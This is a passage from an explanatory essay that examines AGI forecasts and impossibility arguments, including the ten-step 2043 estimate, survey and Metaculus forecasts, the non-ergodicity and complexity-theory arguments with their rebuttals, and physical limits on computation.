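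So a sceptic has a stronger case for a long wait if several things are missing rather than one. But the gaps might be connected. A system with a good model of how the world works would probably generalize better too, and one that kept learning could improve its own world model. Developers may also have already closed part of the gap, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

#### From invention to use

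Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years. If a new method took as long to become useful, Alexander's 25 percent point would move from three years to eight and his median from nine to 14. He expects a much shorter delay, because most of those five years went to scaling up, and companies already have the machines. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, developers would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had, and progress would then resume where it had stopped.

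That assumes one of the alternatives works and runs well on chips designed for present models, and it might not. Transformers spread partly because they suit processors that do many calculations at once. A method that had to work through its data strictly in order could use much less of the same data centre's computing power.

Byrnes expects an even shorter delay than Alexander does. He thinks that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, it will take between zero and 30 person-years of research to turn it into a system far better than people at almost everything. His doubts about language models therefore don't lead him to expect a gentle or distant transition. Some of his critics reply that the first version of any method is inefficient, and that programs took many years to go from competent to superhuman play in chess and Go. They suggest that an early brain-like system might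 need a thousand times as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning.

Whether that would cause a long delay depends on how much computing a brain does. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a thousand lifetimes of brain activity amount to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about twice the computing used to train Grok 4 and a tenth of what Colossus 2 could do in nine months. The machines for the new method would already exist. By Dettmers's estimate, the total is 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, 100,000 times what Colossus 2 could do in that time, and the inventors would have to wait for better algorithms or far larger machines.

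## How the argument changes with the forecast date

If AGI took another 15 years to build, the claim that it will not exist by 2050 would be false, but the same claim about 2035 would still be true. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) presents the most detailed case for a claim with a specific date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's report on the brain.

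The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this *transformative AGI* and stress how strict the definition is. It would exclude an AGI with superhuman abilities that cost too much to run, as well as a cheap one with uneven abilities.

### Ten steps to 2043

They break the forecast into ten steps and estimate the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the steps above it have succeeded.

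| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Producers of chips and electricity expand their output massively | 46% |
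| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five chances multiply to 1.06 percent and the last five to 38 percent, which gives 0.4 percent for the whole list. No step looks hopeless, and ten steps with a 58 percent chance each would give about the same result.

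The paper's title could easily mislead readers who define AGI differently. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 60 percent chance that researchers will have the algorithms for AGI by 2043. If AGI is defined by ability alone, the steps about cost, robots and mass production no longer apply, although someone would still have to be able to afford to run the system at least once. Multiplying the 60 percent by the chance of avoiding all five derailments gives a 23 percent chance of AGI by 2043, or 9 percent if the system must also learn faster than people.

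### What the cost step assumes

The third step has the lowest chance and is the part of the paper closest to the hardware arguments of Krauss and Dettmers. Because nobody knows how much computation an AGI will need, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the possibilities into ten bins and give each a 10 percent chance. Eight bins cover one order of magnitude each, in a range around the human level. The other two cover everything below that range and everything above it.

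They then estimate how far the cost of computation will fall by 2043, giving a tenfold fall a 98 percent chance and a hundredfold fall a 48 percent chance. The bin that needs a tenfold fall therefore adds 9.8 percentage points to the 16 percent total, and the bin that needs a hundredfold fall adds 4.8. The other eight bins together add little more than one point.

This arithmetic also implies a pessimistic starting point. Any bin that was already affordable in 2023 would have added its full 10 points and raised the total to about 25 percent. So even the lowest bin, roughly four orders of magnitude below the human level, was too expensive by a factor of ten, and a machine that needed as much computation as a brain was too expensive by a factor of around 100,000. In 2023, $25 rented about ten H100s for an hour, with a combined peak of 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. The calculation must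 therefore assume that the brain performs something like 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, as Dettmers estimated.

If Carlsmith is right instead, and the ten bins are spread around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, six of them would have been affordable in 2023. The chance of passing the cost step would then rise from 16 percent to about 76 percent, and the chance of passing all ten steps would rise from 0.4 percent to 1.9 percent. The brain estimate determines whether cost is a serious obstacle, but the other nine steps would keep the total low either way.

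The forecast's hardware data stop in May 2023, so later chips offer a partial check. For the cost of computation to fall a hundredfold in 20 years, computation per dollar must double every three years. Between Nvidia's A100 and GB300, it doubled about every 2.7 years. If that pace continued from 2023, the cost would fall tenfold by 2032, a hundredfold by 2041 and a thousandfold by 2050. The hundredfold fall would come only two years before the 2043 deadline, and a slight slowdown would delay it past then, so near-even odds were a reasonable guess.

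Events since then have favoured the tenfold fall. The GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much computation per dollar as the H100, which is more than a third of the doublings needed for a tenfold improvement. Early tests of Rubin suggest that the improvement has continued. These results are much weaker evidence about the 2040s, when conventional chips may be close to their physical limits. The earlier estimate of how much silicon can still improve allows the electricity cost of a computation to fall a hundredfold but not a thousandfold.

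A more optimistic chip forecast would barely change the result. Raising the chance of a hundredfold fall from 48 percent to 80 percent adds 3.2 percentage points to the probability of the cost step, and raises the chance of all ten steps from 0.4 percent to 0.48 percent.

Software could matter more. The cost of running a model of fixed ability has been falling about 3.2-fold a year, apart from any effect of cheaper hardware. If researchers had a working but extremely expensive AGI in 2035, and its cost fell at that rate, it would be 10,000 times cheaper by 2043. A fixed 10 percent for each bin doesn't distinguish this case from one in which researchers get their first AGI in 2042 and have a year to make it affordable. (The rate comes from tasks that models can already do, and nobody knows whether it would hold for an AGI.)

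### Moving the deadline

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimate a 41 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2100. This is a hundred times the probability they give for 2043, using the same definition and list of steps. For the probabilities of the ten steps to multiply to 41 percent, they have to average about 91 percent.

The estimate for 2100 also shows that they don't expect hardware to stop improving. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so the cost step must have at least a 41 percent chance by 2100. If costs stopped falling after a hundredfold improvement, only two of the ten bins would become affordable, and the step's chance could not exceed 20 percent.

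An earlier deadline makes each of the first five steps less likely. With a deadline of 2033, researchers have ten fewer years to find the algorithms and a faster way of learning. On the 2.7-year trend, costs will only just have fallen tenfold by then, so the cost step has at most about a 10 percent chance under the paper's bins. The deadline most directly affects the expansion of chips and power, because the waits for power stations and transmission lines are so long that much of the power needed in 2033 would have to be on order already.

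By 2063 the same trend would have cut costs almost 30,000-fold, enough to make four bins and part of a fifth affordable. The chance of passing the cost step would then be above 40 percent, provided some successor to present chips keeps the trend going. Forty years would also be long enough to build almost any number of factories and power stations, so the production step would depend on whether anyone wanted to pay for them.

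The $25 limit and the need for robots are part of the definition of transformative AGI, so they apply at every forecast date, although extra time makes them easier to satisfy. If some step is impossible, its probability is zero for 2100 as well as for 2033.

The probabilities of derailment are harder to adjust for a later date. A longer period contains more opportunities for a war, but it also leaves more time to recover from one. If wars were a constant yearly risk that ended AI progress for good, a 70 percent chance of avoiding them over 20 years would shrink to 25 percent over the 77 years to 2100. Treating all five derailments this way would leave a 2.3 percent chance of avoiding every one, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could not have arrived at 41 percent even if all the technical steps were certain. Their figures make sense only if most derailments just delay progress, since a ten-year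 delay starting in 2035 would prevent AGI by 2043 but barely change the chance of AGI by 2100.

A 0.4 percent chance of AGI by 2043, spread evenly over 20 years, is about 0.02 percent a year. For the total to reach 41 percent by 2100, the chance in each year after 2043 has to average about 0.9 percent, roughly 45 times as much. By the paper's own estimates, it would be a serious mistake to treat the 0.4 percent as a permanent fact about AGI.

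### The trouble with multiplying steps

Forecasters tend to distrust estimates built from long lists of steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on roughly even odds at each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver's estimate had overlooked how the stages were connected, since a candidate strong enough to survive the first few was much more likely to survive the rest. Critics call this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and several readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of making it.

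Multiplication itself is not the mistake. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The formula holds however closely A and B are connected. If each has a 50 percent chance and they always succeed or fail together, the chance of both is 50 percent. The formula gives that answer when the second factor, the chance of B once A has happened, is set to 100 percent. It gives 25 percent only if someone mistakenly leaves the second factor at 50 percent.

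Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did update on the earlier steps. They agree that AI progress, running costs and the expansion of manufacturing are heavily correlated, and say that their forecast for chip production would be far below 46 percent without those steps. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent. Whether they updated enough is a matter of judgment, and there are reasons to doubt it.

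The fifth step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the world already has AGI algorithms, systems that learn faster than people, running costs under $25 an hour and cheap robots. Investors would then have a very strong incentive to build chip factories. The number of factories needed and the running cost both depend on how much computation an AGI uses. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have the peak speed to run 20 million human-equivalent systems on Carlsmith's central estimate and about 20 on Dettmers's. If the cost step succeeds, the computation required is probably near the low end of the estimates, and far fewer new factories would be enough.

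Small errors of this kind compound. If the true chance of failure at each step is half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate, the 60 percent becomes 80, the 16 percent becomes 58, and the product becomes 12 percent instead of 0.4, or 30 times as much. They think any product above 10 percent requires unreasonably high probabilities. A product of 10 percent requires the ten chances to average 79 percent, which is high for ten uncertain steps but would be ordinary if success at the early ones made the later ones easy.

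Another problem is that some of the steps may not be necessary. An AGI would not have to learn faster than a person if thousands of copies could learn different things at once and combine the results. Current models already learn in something like this way, from far more text than anyone could read. Companies might not need to perfect robots before AGI either, since AI systems that could do research might design the robots. The probability assigned to each step therefore has to include the chance that AGI could be built without it. Removing the steps on learning and robots raises the overall probability from 0.4 percent to 1.7 percent.

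A derailment such as a war or recession matters only if it prevents one of the first five steps from succeeding by 2043, because AGI has arrived once all five succeed. The calculation should therefore include the derailments only if the first five probabilities assume that none occur. Otherwise, it counts the same risks twice. Removing the five derailment probabilities still gives only 1.06 percent.

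None of these corrections makes transformative AGI by 2043 likely, but several together raise the estimate a great deal. With Carlsmith's brain estimate, no separate steps for learning and robots, and no derailments, the remaining factors are 60 percent for algorithms, 76 percent for cost and 46 percent for production, which multiply to 21 percent. The paper's conclusion is fairly robust to an error in one step, but it is sensitive to a general tendency to pessimism, which is hard to detect by checking the steps one at a time.

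### A model with the date in it

A much simpler calculation shows what the date does by itself. The earlier formula for closing a gap gives one waiting time for one known gap. Suppose instead that nobody knows the gap between what AGI requires and what technology supplies, and that it is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight orders of magnitude. Let D be the number of orders of magnitude that better hardware, more spending and better algorithms have closed by a given year. Then, up to D = 8,

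P(AGI is within reach) = D / 8.

If progress closes half an order of magnitude a year, D is 2.5 after five years and 5 after ten, as the third column of the table shows. The fourth column shows the results if progress slows to a tenth of an order of magnitude a year after year five because money or power has run short.

| Years from now | Fixed technological base | Steady 0.5 orders a year | 0.5 orders a year, then 0.1 after year 5 |
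|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 0% | 63% | 38% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The second column shows the argument from existing hardware, which assumes that the hardware never changes. If so, the chance of AGI is zero this year and still zero in 2100. All three columns use the same beliefs about the gap, so the second differs from the others only because of its assumption about progress.

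These rates are illustrative, but they aren't unrealistically high. Half an order of magnitude a year is 3.2-fold growth, while effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. A tenth of an order of magnitude a year is 26 percent growth, which is slower than even the low end of the projection in *Slowdown After 2028*, and that projection leaves out improvements in algorithms.

The cost step in the 2043 paper uses nearly the same model but assumes slower progress. Like the earlier model, it spreads the requirement evenly on a logarithmic scale, here across ten bins of one order of magnitude each. A hundredfold fall in cost over 20 years, or a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, would bring two of those bins within reach, for a 20 percent chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 16 percent because they aren't sure the hundredfold fall will happen.

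The 100 percent in the table is an artefact. It assumes that some amount of computation within the eight orders is enough, which the critics of today's methods deny. Let q be the probability that no amount is enough without a new method. The formula becomes

P(AGI is within reach) = (1 − q) × D / 8.

With q at 30 percent, steady progress gives 22 percent after five years, 44 percent after ten, and never more than 70 percent. The figures in the fourth column fall to 22, 26 and 35 percent. A new method could raise the ceiling, but when it would arrive is a separate question from the pace of steady progress.

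Years without AGI also change q. Suppose ten years of steady progress close five orders of magnitude and AGI still hasn't appeared. The remaining possibilities are that the gap was between five and eight orders, which had a probability of 0.7 × 3/8, or 26 percent, and that no amount is enough, which had 30 percent. The second now accounts for 53 percent of what is left. On a fixed base, ten more years of failure would tell nobody anything, because the machines would never have tested a larger amount. So a sceptic about today's methods gets better evidence from a decade of rapid growth that fails than from a decade of stagnation. (This assumes that developers would quickly notice and use enough computation once they had it.)

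In every version of the argument, the probability of AGI by a given date can only stay the same or rise as the date moves later, because a system that exists by 2035 has also arrived by 2050. Anyone who gives AGI a lower probability by 2050 than by 2035 has made an arithmetic error or changed the definition of AGI.

However, the chance of AGI arriving in any single year can fall. Each year adds about six percentage points to the total before the slowdown and a little over one afterwards. If AGI has not arrived by the end of year five, the chance that it comes in the sixth year is 9 percent with steady progress and under 2 percent with the slowdown, setting q aside. Some forecasters therefore expect AGI either fairly soon or after a long delay. They think the next few years of unusually fast growth will cover a large part of the possible range, and that each later year will cover much less.

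The result also depends on the assumption that probability is spread evenly. Someone confident that the gap is between six and eight orders of magnitude would put no probability on AGI arriving in the first 12 years of steady progress and all of it on the next four. They could correctly reject AGI within ten years and still expect it within 16. Two people can therefore agree about how fast technology improves and disagree completely about whether AGI will arrive by a given date.

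### What other forecasters are predicting

The probability that forecasters assign to a date depends on what must exist by then and which disasters they assume won't happen. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

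Survey respondents put the odds for 2043 close to even, compared with 0.4 percent from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The survey excluded wars and depressions, but leaving all the derailments out of the 2043 paper only raises its estimate to about 1 percent. Some of the remaining difference arises because the survey question covered when machines could do the tasks, whether or not anyone had put them to work, so respondents did not have to allow time for mass production of robots and chips, as the paper does. The rest is disagreement about the technology, or a lack of careful thought on one side or the other, since respondents spent minutes on a question that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split into ten parts.

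The survey suggests that many researchers' answers weren't settled, because the forecast depended on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when every *occupation* could be fully automated, and the combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116, 69 years later than when the question was about tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task more cheaply should be able to do every occupation.

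Forecasts also change over time. A similar survey in 2022 had put the 50 percent date at 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Within a year, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Judged by the forecast for tasks, the claim "AGI will not exist by 2050" went from more likely than not to less likely than not, although 2050 was only a year closer.

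Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, avoids some of this vagueness by listing tests that a system must pass. Its question about a "weakly general" AI requires one system that can hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. A harder question requires a system that can withstand two hours of questioning by judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert-level exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car from its instructions. Assembling the car requires robotics, so a failure to build dexterous hands could delay the forecast date for the harder question without affecting the date for the easier one. Neither question requires the system to cost less than a person, which is the hardest step in the 2043 paper.

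*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has AI systems overtake the best human programmers at AI companies in March 2027. This milestone is much easier than AGI by any of the definitions above, because the programmers' work is only a small part of what a human mind can do. It matters to the forecast because such systems could speed up the research that leads to AGI. In the model with the dated gap, D would then grow faster as the gap gets smaller, and the chance of AGI in each year would rise just when the cost of chips and power was pulling it down.

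## Arguments that would hold whatever technology arrives

Someone who claims that AGI is impossible, not just out of reach by some date, doesn't have to assume that technology will stand still. But they have to show that the requirement R exceeds the capacity of every machine and method that people could ever build, which is much more to prove.

Physics has a few arguments that hold whatever technology arrives. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, so a proposed one can be rejected without examining its design. Rutherford's remark about proton beams was weaker, because neutrons got around the obstacle he had in mind. An argument that AGI is impossible has to identify an obstacle that no method can get around. Writers have looked for one in the mathematics of complex systems, in the theory of computation and in the physical limits on computers.

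### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate an argument from a book they first published in 2022:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a person living in a natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
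4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour of a human mind.

They say explicitly that this claim is not about speed or hardware. They define a complex system as one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. Their central mathematical claim is that such systems are *non-ergodic*.

In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Someone who rolls one die a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so does someone who rolls a million dice once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows each round by a factor of

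(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05.

But a player who wins half the rounds and loses the other half has a growth factor per round of

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

So the average grows by 5 percent a round, while the typical player loses about 5 percent. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents left. Only about one player in seven ends with more than $100, and the average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

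Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training selects a model with a low average error on past examples. That average reliably predicts future errors only if future examples come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition because both are non-ergodic, and that a model's good results in training and testing therefore guarantee nothing about its later performance.

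The gamble doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because simple arithmetic describes it completely. They acknowledge that it doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which they say lack its regularity. The argument then depends on a lack of recurring patterns, but a process can be non-ergodic and still have them. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. The average over all coins is 50 percent heads, but no single coin averages that over time, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after nine heads in ten tosses, the odds are 43 million to one that the coin is the first kind, and its future is easy to predict. A learner can cope with a non-ergodic process by working out which course the process is on.

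If human surroundings had no recurring patterns, people couldn't cope with them either. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they say the human brain has this ability. As strict materialists, they accept that the brain is a physical organ. Their argument that no machine could do the same depends on the claim that nobody can model the brain.

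Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. For example, they ask self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. He also finds that their definition of a complex system comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it nearly amounts to "a system that nobody can model well enough to predict". A textbook on complex systems that they cite for support says that such systems are algorithmic.

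### Whether anyone could obtain the model

A common reply to claims of this kind is that brains are physical objects and computers can simulate physical objects. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, although it would have to be a quantum computer. If he is right, a large enough machine could simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, they argue, simulating a brain would require the equations governing roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, the particles' initial state, and a description of the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They claim that nobody can obtain such a model, not that a computer couldn't run it.

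Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will measure 10<sup>26</sup> particles. But a simulation probably doesn't need the exact position of each one, since a brain keeps working even though heat constantly moves its molecules at random. It is hard to know which details a simulation does need. Biologists mapped the connections between a worm's 302 neurons decades ago, but nobody has simulated them convincingly, which is evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view.

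They also argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and could not predict an open environment. This is true, but AGI doesn't require such predictions. A simulated person who could reason, talk and learn as well as the original would be an AGI even if nobody could predict what it would say next, just as people can't predict what their colleagues will say.

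A more basic objection is that engineers may not need a model of the brain. According to Rapaport, the book holds that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. He distinguishes *emulation*, which reproduces the steps a system takes to get its results, from *simulation*, which only has to produce the same results. He thinks most AI researchers want the results, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. Developers can train a neural network to recognize speech or translate a sentence without writing down how people do it. They choose a network and a training method, and the training finds the weights.

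Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They add that it assumes a fixed function, while the demands on a mind keep changing. These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as proof that AGI is possible, but they don't show that training will fail. A method can work without a guarantee, as evolution did when it produced human brains without using a model of anything.

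The remaining claim, that the necessary models "are not and will not become achievable", is a forecast about science. Rapaport noticed that, in their book, Landgrebe and Smith say complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model. To conclude that modelling these systems is impossible, they also need the premise that no other type exists, and he finds no proof of it in the book. They now write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole, even with the help of computers. They may be right, but their argument relies on this assumption about mathematics in the same way that Dettmers's relies on the assumption that chips will stop improving. Their assumption is also harder to test because, unlike Dettmers, they give no deadlines.

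### Their evidence from benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that AI systems are becoming more general. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. The best models were scoring close to 80 percent when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

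Memorized solutions make a model's score too high, while tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. About 82 of the test's 500 problems are flawed, which could account for much of the 20 percent that the best models were still getting wrong. So the audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that they were too high overall.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder test designed to limit memorization. When it came out in September 2025, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, compared with over 70 percent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking, while acknowledging that longer and harder tasks explain some of it. They give only the scores at release. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 55.6 percent for GPT-5.2 on the test's public problems. This figure is self-reported, and public problems can leak into training data over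 time. Still, if the low scores in September showed a fixed limit of the method, they should not have more than doubled in three months.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks can't prove AGI impossible, and that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist memorization. But they predict that constantly renewed tests, using material that isn't in the training data, will show that machines can't cope with anything new. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against that prediction. Landgrebe and Smith's paper appeared five weeks after those results but doesn't discuss them.

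### A proof about learning from people

Computational complexity theory can support a more exact claim of impossibility. For some problems, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and faster machines hardly help. If a problem described by n bits takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, a 100-bit problem takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would keep a machine that does 10<sup>20</sup> steps a second running for about 400 years. A machine twice as fast could handle only 101 bits in the same time. A proof that building an AGI is a problem of this kind would not depend on any forecast about chips.

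Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have one. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn a program for human-like behaviour from examples, and they make the task as easy as they can:

- Human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.
- Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and of how people behave in them.
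- Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- The program has to fit in a given amount of memory, but Ingenia can buy more.
- The method only has to succeed some of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better than guessing.

Suppose that in situation s, people might show any of |B<sub>s</sub>| behaviours out of |B| possible ones. A random guess is then human-like with probability |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B|. Ingenia's program A has to satisfy

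Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n),

where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d.

The proof that nobody can do this efficiently uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that pair a string of bits with an answer of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is *NP-hard*, which means that no efficient method exists unless a large family of famously difficult problems is easy after all. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

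1. Suppose an efficient method for Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect one must exist. If it doesn't, there is very probably none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

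They conclude that any AI built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. But nothing in the proof depends on the date, so if it were valid, it would apply equally in 2100.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that step 2 is the weak point. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, while those in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate. A method might learn well from human behaviour and fail on some of these other distributions. The proof works only if Ingenia's method has to succeed on all of them, but then the task is to learn any efficiently computable function from examples, rather than to imitate people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these functions can't be learned efficiently.

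To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even show that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

Photographs are learnable because they have structure, and some networks suit that structure even before training. Researchers call such a built-in tendency an *inductive bias*. Human behaviour also has structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A proof that AGI cannot be built would have to describe this structure mathematically and show that no inductive bias could exploit it.

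One possible repair to the argument is that human behaviour may be unlearnable because people with pen and paper can follow very complicated procedures, including encryption, whose results are practically impossible to predict without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people need the paper because their working memory is small, and that learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. If the examples include neither the steps nor the key, the task is hopeless but also uninteresting, and a person couldn't do it either.

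Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that real engineers face a harder problem than Ingenia, because real data are messy. Guerzhoy replies that Ingenia's task is easier in some ways, such as having error-free data, but may be harder in another, because it requires success on arbitrary distributions. The real task could therefore be easier than Ingenia's. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he accepts that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for AGI.

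Gwern Branwen's reply to complexity arguments also relies on the difference between a typical problem and the worst problem of its type. Walsh makes the same point but adds that the shortcuts AI uses have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some kinds of problem. People can't solve those problems either, so an AGI doesn't have to.

A theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of general ability. If a critic can choose each task's weight, a system's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. A system that scores 95 percent on 99 tasks and zero on another averages about 94 percent if all tasks count equally, and zero if only the last one counts. Few people, if any, would pass a test of general intelligence that counted only their worst subject. A claim that something is or isn't an AGI therefore has to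 specify the tasks and their weights.

Even a repaired version of the proof would leave open the possibility of AGI that doesn't behave like a person. Ingenia can use any method, but the goal in the proof is human-like behaviour, whereas AGI requires human-level *ability*. Chess programs beat every human player without choosing the moves a person would. The reasoning training behind recent language models also rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way.

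### How far away the physical limits are

Physics limits what any computer can do, whatever its design. In 1962 Hans Bremermann used the energy contained in matter to argue that a kilogram of it can process at most about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a similar limit from the greatest speed at which a quantum system can move from one distinguishable state to another:

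operations per second = 2E / (πħ).

Here E is the system's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>-34</sup> joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram contains 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which gives about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second.

Nobody could build that machine in practice, because it would have to turn all its matter into energy and then control the result. The table therefore includes two lower limits, each for a computer that uses one gigawatt. The first is the Landauer limit if each operation erases one bit at body temperature. The second is based on the estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023.

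| Limit | Operations a second | Multiple of Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> | Multiple of Dettmers's 10<sup>21</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, for one kilogram | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Landauer's, at one gigawatt | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 300 trillion | 300 million |
| Conventional chips, at one gigawatt | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 300 million | 300 |

Even the lowest of these limits would allow hundreds of minds to run at once, by Dettmers's high estimate of the brain's computing power. Walsh gives physical limits as one of his reasons for doubting runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he thinks they are probably much higher for electronic machines than for biological ones. Physical limits don't stop AI from matching people, though they may well restrict how far it can surpass them.

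The limits would matter if finding an AGI required trying every possible program. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's rate for the age of the Earth, could process about 10<sup>92</sup> bits. That isn't enough to try every string of 310 bits, and any program that could think would be far longer. But evolution and machine learning build on partial successes instead of trying every possibility. Physical limits would show that AGI is impossible only if nothing much better than blind search could work, and the proof about Dr. Ingenia doesn't establish that.

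### What the human brain proves

The brain is an example of general intelligence that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on 20 watts and acquires an adult's skills in a few decades. Any argument that general intelligence as such needs more matter or power than that must be wrong. The brain also shows that a process with no understanding of minds, evolution, can produce one given enough time. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, and van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that some program could behave as people do, but both deny that people could build such a mind.

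The brain doesn't prove that a *digital* computer can be generally intelligent, because a digital computer may not be able to reproduce whatever in the brain's activity makes a person intelligent. Deutsch's principle implies that some computer could, but it remains a conjecture, and his computer was a quantum one. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Rapaport cites, thinks the brain is a mechanism that computes in a broader sense than digital computers do. If he is right and the difference matters, engineers might need another kind of machine. An argument against digital computers would then still be about a particular technological base, though a very broad one.

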